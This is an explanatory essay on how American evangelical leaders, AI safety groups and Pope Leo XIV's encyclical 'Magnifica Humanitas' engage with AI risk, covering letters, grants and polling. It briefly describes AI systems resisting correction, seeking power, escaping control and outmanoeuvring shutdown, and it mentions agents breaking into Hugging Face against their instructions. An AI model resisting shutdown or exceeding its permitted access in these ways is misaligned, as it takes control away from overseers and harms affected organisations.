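Little is known about how congregations receive any of this, because hardly anyone has studied it. The best-known ethnographer of apocalyptic stories about AI is Beth Singler, a British anthropologist who trained in religious studies. She wrote her doctorate on the Indigo Children, a New Age idea with an active online following, and used similar methods to study AI. She reads and joins online discussions, collects posts and images, and attends events in person.

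For a 2019 article on hope and despair about AI, Singler spent time among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and among groups preoccupied with superintelligence. In 2020 she published a study of social media users who called themselves "blessed by the algorithm" when a website or app treated them well. Another study looked at pictures that imitate Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand reaching for a human one. She found religious language and imagery in places most people would consider secular.

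Her work helps explain why warnings about AI sound religious to a critic like Andreessen, and perhaps why preachers find them so easy to adopt. It doesn't show whether the warnings are true, since a real danger can also remind people of Revelation. It also reveals little about churchgoers, because people who post about superintelligence have chosen the subject, while a congregation hears about it because the pastor brought it up. Online research also misses what members say to one another after the service.

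There is almost no published fieldwork on how congregations respond to preaching about AI. Lifeway asked Protestants whether they would value a sermon on AI, but not what they had already heard or what they had done about it. Ministries' websites preserve what preachers said but very little of how listeners responded, and the woman who wrote to Wright is a rare exception.

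## Evangelical leaders and AI safety organisations

Since 2025, several prominent American evangelicals have signed open letters warning about machines that nobody can control, sometimes with help from AI safety organisations, which work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. There is little evidence of what congregations think about AI, and it is unclear whether they will follow their leaders. In 2006, a larger group of evangelical leaders called for action on climate change, and most white evangelicals did not follow.

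### A letter to the "AI President"

Southern Baptists were writing about AI before AI safety organisations took much interest in them. In 2019, the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission released a statement of principles on AI. The commission's president said that no other issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI, according to Christianity Today (2019).

Four years later the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment", as Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* describes the resolution as the first definitive statement on AI ethics from a national denomination. Such resolutions are not binding, but delegates from the churches vote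 on them. Richard Land, who led the commission until 2013, argues in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that they are a serious indicator of the denomination's consensus.

On 21 May 2025, two ministers with ties to Donald Trump wrote to him about AI. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders and founder of a public relations firm, had served on an evangelical board during Trump's first campaign. Samuel Rodriguez, who heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at the 2017 inauguration. In their letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), they praised Trump as "the AI President" and the world's leader "by Divine Providence". They wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

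That phrase is close to the AI risk argument, but the ministers also wrote that America must win the AI race and that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. These wishes are hard to reconcile with that argument, because competition is one of the main reasons to expect companies to deploy systems they cannot control. Perhaps Moore and Rodriguez wanted America to race to build useful tools but not superintelligence. If so, they did not explain how a government could limit the race in this way.

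In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. Moore listed uncontrollable machines, weapons and the disruption of office work among the dangers, but he also worried about overreaction. He blamed "bad, paranoid policy" for what he called a 30-year stop on nuclear power in the United States. Campaigners who want an international halt to superintelligence may find him an awkward ally.

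The ministers asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, and to include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive was not commercial. They did not ask for a law. Reporters still mostly treated the letter as a warning. Fox News reported that the faith leaders feared AI was advancing at an out-of-control pace, though the same article quoted their wish to see it accelerate responsibly.

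The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technology away from extreme risks, did much to promote the letter. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reported that FLI representatives shared it with journalists. According to FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the letter's launch took place at a conference in Washington where Moore sat on a panel with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and a Microsoft adviser on religious freedom. FLI also hosts the text, with a form for new signatories.

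None of this shows that FLI wrote the letter. FLI constantly contrasts helpful tools with uncontrollable machines, so the ministers may well have picked up the contrast from FLI. But FLI sees the race to build ever more powerful AI as the problem, and it is unlikely to have chosen to tell Trump that America must win.

The Christian Post counted about a dozen prominent evangelicals among the signatories at the launch, including Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The list later grew to 32 names, including four more people from Rodriguez's organisation, a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father". Anyone who leads a faith community could fill in the form to sign, so the later names are weak evidence of support among evangelical leaders, let alone their members.

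### From Rome to Athens

The next statement carried more evangelical authority. In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders met at a summit on AI ethics in Rome and signed a joint statement. The American Security Foundation organised both the summit and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI*. Walter Kim signed as president of the National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body for evangelical denominations. Other signatories included Moore, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, the science and faith organisation that Francis Collins founded.

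Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their statement at length. The signatories wanted AI to be accurate and transparent, to protect privacy and security, and to serve human dignity and the common good. They also set a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a ban on superintelligence the same week, with very similar conditions for lifting it.

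This red line is far clearer than anything in the letter to Trump. It commits the signatories to holding back a technology, and it does not mention an American victory. But the document also covered bias, children, human relationships and the worship of machines, and the organisers seem to have had other priorities. Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, told Deseret News (*Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith*, 2025) that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". Church News (2026) reports that when the group met again in Athens in May 2026, its executive director, Meredith Potter, said the aim was to get religious leaders to press AI developers to reflect the good that religion and ethics do in the world. Developers could do that and still build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

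The participants reaffirmed the statement in Athens. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* describes the statement as centred on five principles, and superintelligence is not one of them. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, written for The Wall Street Journal that July, Kim called the same principles "the moral architecture of the AI age" and argued that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". That is a sensible way to reassure conservative readers, but the red line he signed in Rome would put a brake on AI development.

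Religious leaders were more specific when Congress had a decision to make. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes two appeals from that autumn. In one, 43 faith leaders urged Congress not to use a defence bill to stop states from making their own AI laws, a measure known as preemption. In the other, a coalition that included Kim's association asked the House to restrict AI chatbots.

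Southern Baptist leaders returned to the subject in June 2026 with the Brentwood Statement on the use of AI in ministry. In The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026), the main drafter, Jason Thacker, says he wants churches to "critically engage these tools, not uncritically embrace nor reject them". The statement's themes include truth, privacy and trust. Lifeway, which led the work, had found similar worries among Protestant churchgoers. The warnings about uncontrollable machines, by contrast, come from a letter that FLI helped to launch and a summit that a foundation organised. This suggests that evangelical leaders who write about AI for their own churches have more immediate concerns, though it doesn't make the warnings insincere.

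### Grants, lessons and a network of pastors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since put money into religious work. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, with most expected to be between $100,000 and $150,000. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or political candidates. FLI gave priority to projects that could show an impact within a year.

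Applicants also had to name moral "red lines". FLI told them that each group could decide its own, but in the same document it hoped that religious leaders would draw red lines "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable". As an example, it quoted the sentence about uncontrollable machines from the letter to Trump, which FLI had helped to launch.

Sixteen projects won grants, across several faiths and continents. Those aimed at evangelicals vary a good deal:

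- The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will cover the "theologically sound use of AI" in a podcast, at a women's conference and in training for church leaders.
- Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI.
- Another project will hold small-group sessions in American churches on what AI can do and what risks it may bring.
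- A further grant will pay for work with leaders of the worldwide evangelical movement.

Wheaton's pastors could finish their course without hearing the AI risk argument. FLI may think a congregation that has discussed chatbots will be more willing to discuss superintelligence later. That is plausible, but the congregation could also conclude that it has already dealt with AI.

FLI has hired people who know these communities. Will Jones leads its religious programme. According to Future of Life Institute's *Brian J. A. Boyd*, Boyd, its U.S. Faith Liaison, has degrees in philosophy and theology from Notre Dame and Oxford and sits on an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists FLI funding for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that works on marriage and child well-being. Boyd can talk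 to a conservative Catholic or a Baptist professor as a colleague, but Wade, the Nebraska rancher, might see little difference between a think tank in Washington and a laboratory in San Francisco.

A separate Future of Life Institute programme, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, comes closer to ordinary congregations. It offered up to $5 million in total to groups ranging from trade unions to parents. One grant went to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy institute, and its partner AI and Faith. The two partners announced lessons for non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle in IST's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

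The partners planned material on how AI works and how it could go wrong, with discussion guides, short videos and reading lists that a pastor or imam could adapt. They also planned an online hub to show members how to take part in public consultations. Both places are sensible choices for a pilot because they have large religious communities close to the technology industry. But success there would be little evidence that the material would work in a Baptist church in rural Georgia, where hardly anyone works in software.

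The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) lists mostly academics and technologists. One teaches at Wheaton and several have links to Muslim organisations, but none is listed as the pastor of an evangelical church. The partners may be consulting pastors in other ways.

One member of the committee works for the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety organisation that has started its own network for clergy. A draft web page for the network, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, offers pastors an eight-week Bible study and a handbook with a model church policy on AI, sermon ideas and a closing blessing. Members can keep their names private, and the Alliance says it does not want party endorsements from them. It scheduled the first online meeting for 23 June 2026.

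The Alliance appeals to pastors by comparing them to Ezekiel, the prophet whom God appointed as a watchman to warn the people of danger. The comparison is well chosen because a watchman can warn of an army without predicting the end of the world, so even pastors who dislike end-times preaching can use the passage. But it also implies that pastors who stay silent are failing in their duty, which some may resent hearing from a campaign group.

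None of these organisations appears to have published an evaluation of its work with churches. FLI asked for measurable aims in its $5 million programme and makes renewals depend on progress reports, so it may have unpublished evidence. It also listed polls of religious opinion among the projects it might fund, but no such poll appears in the 16 summaries.

The Institute for Security and Technology could run a basic test of the lessons without much difficulty. It could recruit 40 churches, give the lessons to 20 chosen at random in the autumn, and give them to the other 20 in the spring. Before the spring lessons began, it could ask members of all 40 churches what they think the danger is, whom they believe about it and what they want done. It could not learn any of this from attendance figures, though they are much easier to collect.

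### What the companies want from clergy

AI companies are also courting religious leaders. In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met clergy in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*). The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the roundtable and planned more in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helped set it up, said that "regulation can't keep up with this" and hopes the companies will eventually agree to follow a set of shared principles.

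Anthropic has been the most active, at least in public. Religious leaders helped with the document that sets out how its chatbot, Claude, should behave, and the company held a series of meetings with them in 2026. That August, Anthropic's Chloe Lubinski, a Christian whose job title is spiritual director, led a session at a Nashville summit of four mainline Protestant denominations. Deseret News' *How should Christians think about AI* (2026) reports that the group discussed how to respond to AI with courage instead of fear. The four denominations have 12 million members in total and are generally more liberal than evangelical churches.

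The companies ask religious leaders how their AI should behave, which assumes that the companies will build it. Safety organisations such as FLI ask which kinds of AI nobody should build. Dylan Baker, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the companies' approach skips this question. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a science envoy under President Biden, calls that approach a distraction at best.

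Boyd was more generous than either of them. He thought the companies' approach was partly public relations, but he also saw a moral obligation that they had been slow to recognise and "an earnest questioning" among some of their staff. A pastor could reasonably advise Anthropic on Claude's behaviour and still sign a statement against superintelligence. But clergy who have spent a weekend as a company's guests may find it harder to call for a halt to its main project, and suspicious members of their churches may ask whether the company paid for their stay.

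### Arguments over the alliance

The best reason for evangelicals and AI safety organisations to work together is that both want people to matter more than machines. Kim starts from Genesis, where God makes human beings in his image. He writes that ancient kings justified their power by claiming to be the image of a god, but Genesis gives that dignity to everyone, from slaves to kings. It follows that technology should serve people. An atheist who fears that humanity will lose power over its future can support many of the same laws.

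Appeals to human dignity also support laws that have no bearing on superintelligence. Michael Grayston, a Texas pastor and the founding voice of the Alliance's network, told Chow he was "super fearful" that teenagers would confide in AI companions and become increasingly isolated. A law on companions could satisfy him completely. Safety organisations could answer that coalitions always contain people with different aims, and that conservatives in the Engagious focus groups supported testing and incident reports without accepting the argument about catastrophe. Such a coalition works as long as both sides want the same bill. If Congress protects children from chatbots but does not address superintelligence, one partner may consider its work done.

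Pastors might also persuade people who would ignore a scientist. The experiment by Chu and colleagues gives this only modest support, since Christians' views of Francis Collins improved much more than their views of the vaccine. Unlike a short text in a survey, a pastor knows his members and can return to the subject for years. But many of the churchgoers Lifeway surveyed did not want a sermon about AI.

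Leaders may be able to influence legislators without persuading their own members. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another safety organisation, told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, are "really guided by their faith" and listen to faith leaders. White evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters, so a legislator who met Kim might assume that millions of people agreed with him. But that influence would shrink quickly if the legislator found that nobody at church back home had heard of the Rome statement.

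This gap between leaders and members is the most serious objection to the alliance. There is little polling on what evangelicals think of superintelligence, and Barna's practising Christians were fairly hopeful about AI. The leaders' defenders could fairly say that the leaders are not contradicting their members, because most churchgoers have probably not formed a view on superintelligence, and that leaders are supposed to notice things early. But that is a reason for leaders to start teaching their members, and signing a statement in Rome teaches very few of them.

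Critics can also accuse evangelical leaders of borrowing somebody else's agenda. FLI's money and its help with the letter make the accusation easy, as does the scarcity of believers among effective altruists. For AI in general, the Southern Baptists have a good answer, since they took up the subject well before FLI offered grants to churches. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, also interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology and found that many were worried by the rush to push AI through. The accusation is harder to answer on superintelligence, because the evangelical wording is so close to FLI's.

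Suspicion of outsiders could turn into a conspiracy narrative. The Rome signatories invoked the United Nations' declaration on human rights, and leaders of different religions met at the Vatican to set a moral limit for all of humanity. Followers of prophecy teachers such as Bryan Smith, who fear that rulers will pool their authority under the Antichrist, could see this as the start of that process. FLI publishes lists of its grants, which helps counter claims of secret funding, though people who expect a plot may read the lists as proof of one.

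The risk of partisan capture is clearest in the letter to Trump. Loretta's Black Baptist church would be unlikely to join a campaign that began by telling Trump that Providence had put him in charge. In the letter's defence, Moore and Rodriguez were writing to one man in language he would like, and the wider coalition is more varied. Salguero and Jewish leaders signed in Rome, and FLI's grants include one for work with Presbyterians and one for work with Reform Jews. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing".

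Another drawback of Moore's closeness to Trump is that the administration opposes much of what safety organisations want. Perrigo noted at the time that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had warned that regulation would threaten America's lead over China. If Trump firmly rejects limits on AI, evangelical leaders will have to choose between the coalition and a president most white evangelicals voted for.

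### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

Evangelical leaders faced a similar choice twenty years ago. In February 2006, 86 of them launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, declaring that human activity was changing the climate, that the poor would suffer most and that Congress should limit carbon dioxide emissions by market-based means. The signatories included the national commander of the Salvation Army, the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges and Rick Warren, a best-selling author and the pastor of a Californian megachurch. The list looked stronger than the one on the letter to Trump.

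Before the launch, twenty-two other leaders, including James Dobson of Focus on the Family and Richard Land, asked the National Association of Evangelicals not to take a position, because evangelicals did not agree about global warming. The association took no position, and its president did not sign. A group led by the theologian Calvin Beisner, which later became the Cornwall Alliance, then published a long reply. The group doubted that people were having much effect on the climate and argued that limits on emissions would hurt the poor by making energy more expensive.

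That argument was effective because it accepted the Initiative's moral premise of concern for the poor but drew the opposite conclusion. Critics also objected to the Initiative's funding. The Hewlett Foundation, one of its secular funders, also supported abortion-rights groups, which led some evangelicals to distrust the whole project. In 2007, Dobson and others pressed the National Association of Evangelicals to restrain Richard Cizik, its chief lobbyist, who had campaigned on climate change. Cizik resigned in 2008 after expressing support for same-sex civil unions.

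The Initiative did not win over white evangelicals. Pew Research Center found that the share of them who thought human activity was warming the Earth fell from 34% in 2008 to 28% in 2014. The leaders' campaign may still have persuaded some people, since opinion might have fallen further without it. The share of Republicans who saw solid evidence that the Earth was warming fell from 62% in 2007 to 35% in 2009, according to Pew, and many white evangelicals probably moved with their party.

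Christian broadcasters may have mattered too. Robin Globus Veldman, who did fieldwork among evangelicals in Georgia for *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* (2019), argued that Christian radio and television spread doubts about climate change and presented environmentalists as hostile to the faith. A single statement signed by college presidents is unlikely to counter programmes that people hear every day.

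Several of these conditions are different for AI. In 2006, many Americans already associated climate change with Al Gore and the Democrats, whereas fear of superintelligence isn't tied to either party. Limits on carbon threatened to raise everybody's fuel bills, but a limit on superintelligence would mostly cost a few companies and their investors. Evangelicals also had little against oil companies, while many of them dislike Silicon Valley, especially when its leaders talk about building a god. Parents who have seen a child absorbed in a chatbot don't have to rely on scientists to know that something is wrong.

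The institutions have also changed sides, or at least become less hostile. The National Association of Evangelicals stayed out of the climate campaign, but its president signed in Rome. Land, who helped to keep the association out of that campaign, called the Southern Baptist resolution on AI "very important". Peter Thiel offers religious conservatives a case against limits on AI, but he has far less access to churches than Dobson had through his daily radio show.

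Some of these advantages may not last. Republicans have recently become friendlier to AI companies and Democrats more hostile, so the parties could divide over AI as they did over climate. A future opponent could also copy Beisner by arguing that limits on AI would delay cures for the sick. Moore, who wants the public to hear about AI's benefits, has already made part of that argument. Most importantly, the climate leaders asked Congress for a costly law, which gave their opponents a specific proposal to attack. The letter to Trump asked only for an advisory council, and the red line from Rome is not a bill. Evangelical leaders have not yet asked their members to support a limit on superintelligence that a Republican president opposes.

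## Pope Leo's encyclical on AI and how it was received

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), an encyclical about AI. An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the Church, and now often to everyone else too. It is one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. A pope can use it to set out what the Catholic Church teaches, whereas no evangelical leader can settle what evangelicals believe. The Church expects Catholics to take its moral teaching seriously, but they have more room to disagree with a pope's practical judgements about politics or technology.

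The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates the signing to 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers and began what the Church calls its social teaching. The comparison with *Rerum Novarum* is ambitious, because the Vatican has few powers of its own over AI. Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* points out that the Vatican cannot write safety standards or force companies to disclose how their systems work. It does have a worldwide network of schools, universities, hospitals and charities.

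### What Leo teaches about AI

Most of the encyclical's nearly 43,000 words apply older Catholic principles to AI that already exists. Levin goes through it chapter by chapter in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*. Leo regards technology as part of human history from the beginning and does not oppose it. But he denies that AI is neutral, arguing that it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it.

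Leo starts from human dignity, which he describes as a gift from God that does not depend on a person's "abilities, wealth or position in life". A machine that outperforms someone at work therefore does not reduce that person's worth. He also asks people to accept human limits instead of treating them all as errors to correct, and denies that today's AI systems are conscious.

Pope Leo worries that people will lose their jobs to AI. He suggests retraining, new kinds of taxes and sharing wealth more widely, and he wants governments to stop treating GDP as the main measure of prosperity. He does not seem to expect mass unemployment.

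His language on war is much stronger. Fortune (2026) reports that Leo called it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. At the launch he said that AI must be "disarmed" so that it stops being "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He was referring not only to weapons but also to companies and countries treating AI as an arms race, which he wants them to stop doing.

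Leo is just as concerned about concentrated power. He observes that private companies control most AI and have more resources than many governments. His answer draws on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that people should make decisions at the most local level that can handle them. Wade, the Nebraska rancher, might not know the word, but he would recognise the idea from arguments over who makes decisions for his county.

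Leo illustrates his argument with two building projects from the Bible. In Babel, people try to overcome their limits through technical skill alone. In Jerusalem, the prophet Nehemiah gives each family a section of the city wall to rebuild. Bryan Smith of Endtime Ministries also uses Babel to warn against a few institutions controlling AI. But he expects the Antichrist to take over, while Leo tells scientists, workers, teachers and legislators to start on their sections of the wall. This difference fits Matthew Gabriele's suggestion that Catholic tradition leaves more room for human effort than some Protestant traditions do.

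The encyclical contains parts of the AI risk argument. Levin credits Leo with explaining that developers grow AI more than they design it, and so do not fully understand how it works or everything it can do. That is close to the argument's second step, that developers cannot reliably set a system's goals. Leo also criticises the race for ever more powerful algorithms, which in the AI risk argument is the reason to expect companies to release unsafe systems. The danger he describes is that some people will use AI to dominate others. He does not say that a system might resist correction, seek power for itself or permanently escape human control.

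### The missing superintelligence

The encyclical does not discuss superintelligence or human extinction. The closest passage may be one quoted in *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions*, where Leo accepts that AI is often faster than people and better at calculation, but denies that it has the kind of perspective that lets a person become wiser. A system could lack wisdom and still outmanoeuvre the people trying to switch it off, so this limitation is no reassurance about control.

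The omission surprised people who follow the Vatican, because the Church had covered the subject sixteen months earlier. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note comparing artificial and human intelligence. It described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or surpass people at any mental task. In a passage about war, the note reported that some researchers see AI as an "existential risk" that could threaten humanity's survival, and said this danger "demands serious attention". A doctrinal note has less authority than an encyclical, but Leo did not withdraw it, so Catholics who worry about extinction can still cite it as official support.

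In September 2025, a group of experts also addressed an appeal to Leo, to world leaders and to "all People of Good Will". *Fraternity in the age of AI* gives the text. The group wanted no one to develop superintelligence until there was clear public consent and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. A month later, the Future of Life Institute and the Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome set very similar conditions.

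The drafters called themselves an independent roundtable of experts, technology leaders and scholars from many countries and faiths. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, another version of the text, lists the working group that wrote it, beginning with Paolo Benanti, Pope Francis's former adviser on AI, so the request did not come only from outsiders seeking the Pope's support.

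Much of what the roundtable asked for also appears in the encyclical. Both documents oppose letting AI make life-and-death decisions, a reckless AI race, a few companies holding so much power, and treating AI systems as persons. The notable exception is the roundtable's condition on superintelligence, which has no counterpart in the encyclical.

Leo has not explained why he left it out. One plausible reason is that popes write encyclicals to last, and a forecast about superintelligence could look foolish within a few years. He may also have wanted to write about harms that nobody disputes. A reader commenting on Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* thought that warning about risks many people consider exaggerated could have been counterproductive. Message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues give this some support, since messages about extinction had weak results.

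The omission makes the encyclical less useful to preachers and campaigners, though. Two months after it came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A priest who wanted to preach about that incident would find more in *Magnifica Humanitas* about the company's responsibilities than about agents that ignore their instructions. Campaigners can quote Leo on the race between companies and on concentrated power, but quoting him in support of a ban on superintelligence would attribute to him something he did not teach.

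### AI safety writers and AI companies

People who worry about losing control of AI were pleased that Leo had written about the subject but disappointed by what he wrote. The harshest of them, a reviewer for the AI policy publication Transformer, thought the encyclical read at times like an AI ethics paper from 2022, with sensible advice on bias, water use and data but no serious attention to AI that could transform society. Retraining, the reviewer argued, might help when one factory closes but would not do much if machines could do most jobs. The reviewer also found Leo's language softer than Benanti's earlier warning that the development of superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight".

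Levin called the encyclical wise and practical, and read its call to disarm AI as direct support for international AI safety efforts. But he also thought the Church would need another encyclical soon, preferably before artificial general intelligence arrives. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, found Leo's defence of wage labour superficial. He would readily forgive that for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies and reckless accelerationists, but he considered the encyclical's silence about misaligned superintelligence a worse flaw.

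Critics of the evangelical statements can make the usual complaint about religious coalitions, that church leaders borrowed the language of AI safety organisations. Leo plainly did not, and the organisations got less of what they wanted as a result. His independence could still make him more useful to them in the long run, because a suspicious Catholic has no grant or shared slogan to cite as evidence that they influenced him.

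The encyclical's launch gave suspicious people further grounds for distrust. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican presentation. Wagman (2026) quotes him as admitting that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", which supports Leo's case for outside regulation. Zvi writes in *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the encyclical, that Olah endorsed the document but also made remarks that disagreed with its central point.

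Anthropic had just spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its AI, so appearing beside the Pope was useful to the company. People who already think talk of AI danger is advertising would probably see the ceremony the same way.

Others in the industry were less welcoming. Tech Brew reports that Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take". By August, the supporters included Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). Gates's endorsement may impress legislators, but it will not help with people who believe the conspiracy theory that he wants to implant tracking chips in them.

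### The Trump administration and the American right

Leo had already clashed with President Trump, and the encyclical added AI to their disagreements. The administration had worked hard to deregulate AI, while Leo wants governments to regulate it. He also condemned aggressive war while the United States was at war with Iran.

Reporters wrote about the conflict between Pope Leo and the President. Fortune, for example, described Leo's opposition to letting AI make lethal decisions as "another flash point" with the administration. More people will see headlines about that conflict than will read the encyclical's 43,000 words on Catholic social teaching.

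David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, expressed some approval of Leo's concern about AI dominating people, but argued that governments with sweeping power over AI could use safety as an excuse for censorship and surveillance. A high-distrust public might find this persuasive because Sacks appeals to its distrust of government without asking it to trust AI companies. Leo would presumably reply by invoking subsidiarity, which limits the state as well as the companies, but he does not offer a detailed design for an agency that could restrain a large company without becoming dangerously powerful itself.

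Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI policy, was much angrier. Whelan, in *The Week in AI*, quotes him as calling the encyclical a "deeply anti-American screed in favor of technocratic regulation". Like the AI safety writers, Ball also thought Leo should have considered what people ought to do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet. Leo bases human worth on God's love rather than on ability, which offers a partial answer, but he does not apply it to that case.

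Not all religious conservatives rejected Leo's diagnosis. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a review in First Things, expressed doubts about the document but described AI as a frightening juggernaut accelerating "with few if any restraints". Thiel, whose essay with Wolfe had appeared in the same journal, was far more hostile to Leo's call for regulation.

Leo may get results in Congress on narrower questions. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports interviews with Catholic policy experts who thought the encyclical was shaping conversations there and could help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. These experts have an interest in believing that their Church has influence, and the conversations may not lead to legislation. Congress could also pass laws on both subjects without affecting superintelligence.

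Some Protestants distrust a pope's warning because it comes from a pope. Martin Luther and other reformers identified the papacy with the Antichrist, and a few churches still interpret the news that way. *Pope Leo Calls for Church-Tech Ethics Partnership*, an article in The Trumpet, a magazine published by a small American church that specialises in prophecy, suggests that the Vatican may end up making sure it controls AI itself. Leo's call for shared rules is then taken as evidence that he is seeking power. This is a minority view even among people who expect the end times, but it shows how easily a warning about concentrated power can make people suspicious of the person giving it.

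### How popular the messenger is

Pollsters have asked Americans about Leo several times since his election, but they do not appear to have published results on whether people have heard of *Magnifica Humanitas* or agree with it. His popularity is a rough substitute. In June 2026, the research organisation PRRI published *Competing Visions of America at 250*, based on interviews with more than 5,000 adults. The table gives the share of each group with a favourable view of each man.

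| Group | Pope Leo | Donald Trump |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 56% | 34% |
| Democrats | 73% | 5% |
| Independents | 55% | 25% |
| Republicans | 47% | 79% |
| Catholic Democrats | 79% | 8% |
| Catholic independents | 73% | 29% |
| Catholic Republicans | 67% | 76% |

Leo is more popular than Trump nationally, but not among Republicans, the voters a cross-party coalition most needs to add. These figures suggest that Republicans who have to choose between the two men on AI will usually choose Trump. The choice is closer for Catholic Republicans, most of whom like both men and so have a reason to avoid choosing.

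White Catholics are the group most favourable to Leo, with 75% viewing him favourably, and they prefer him to Trump. White evangelicals are the only religious group in PRRI's results to prefer Trump, and 41% of them have a favourable view of Leo. The share is lower still among Hispanic Protestants, at 35%, which is awkward for campaigners who hope to combine the Pope's authority with that of Samuel Rodriguez, whose organisation represents Hispanic evangelicals. Black Protestants such as Loretta are divided, with 52% viewing Leo favourably.

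Some non-Catholics have no opinion of the pope, so a low figure does not necessarily mean hostility. People can also agree with Leo without liking him. The Institute for Family Studies found that many Trump voters agreed with one of his statements about AI when they did not know it was his.

Views of Leo have also become more partisan. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 adults, also published in June, 78% of Catholics viewed him favourably, down from 84% a year earlier, according to Catholic Culture's *Most US Catholics view Pope favorably*. About half of Catholics thought Trump had been too critical of him. Hertzler-McCain (2026), in *Survey: Pope Leo is very popular*, reports that 84% of Catholics who lean Democratic viewed him favourably, compared with 72% of those who lean Republican. That 12-point gap is modest by American standards, and both ratings would be high for a politician.

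Trump's standing among Catholics may matter as much. Pew found that his approval rating with them fell from 47% at the start of his second term to 30% in October 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pew: Trump's support among Catholic voters drops*). Catholics presumably find it easier to disagree with him now than they did in May. But the Catholics who stopped supporting Trump are not necessarily the ones who doubted Leo, and some may have done so for non-religious reasons, such as prices.

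### What *Laudato Si'* did for climate change

Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, published in June 2015, is a close precedent. In it, Francis accepted the science of climate change and called for urgent action. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026), Leo did for the ethics of AI what Francis had done for the fight against climate change. Francis was well placed to change American minds about a disputed danger, if any pope could, because he was then extremely popular. PRRI found that 90% of white Catholics viewed him favourably in 2015, 15 points more than view Leo favourably now.

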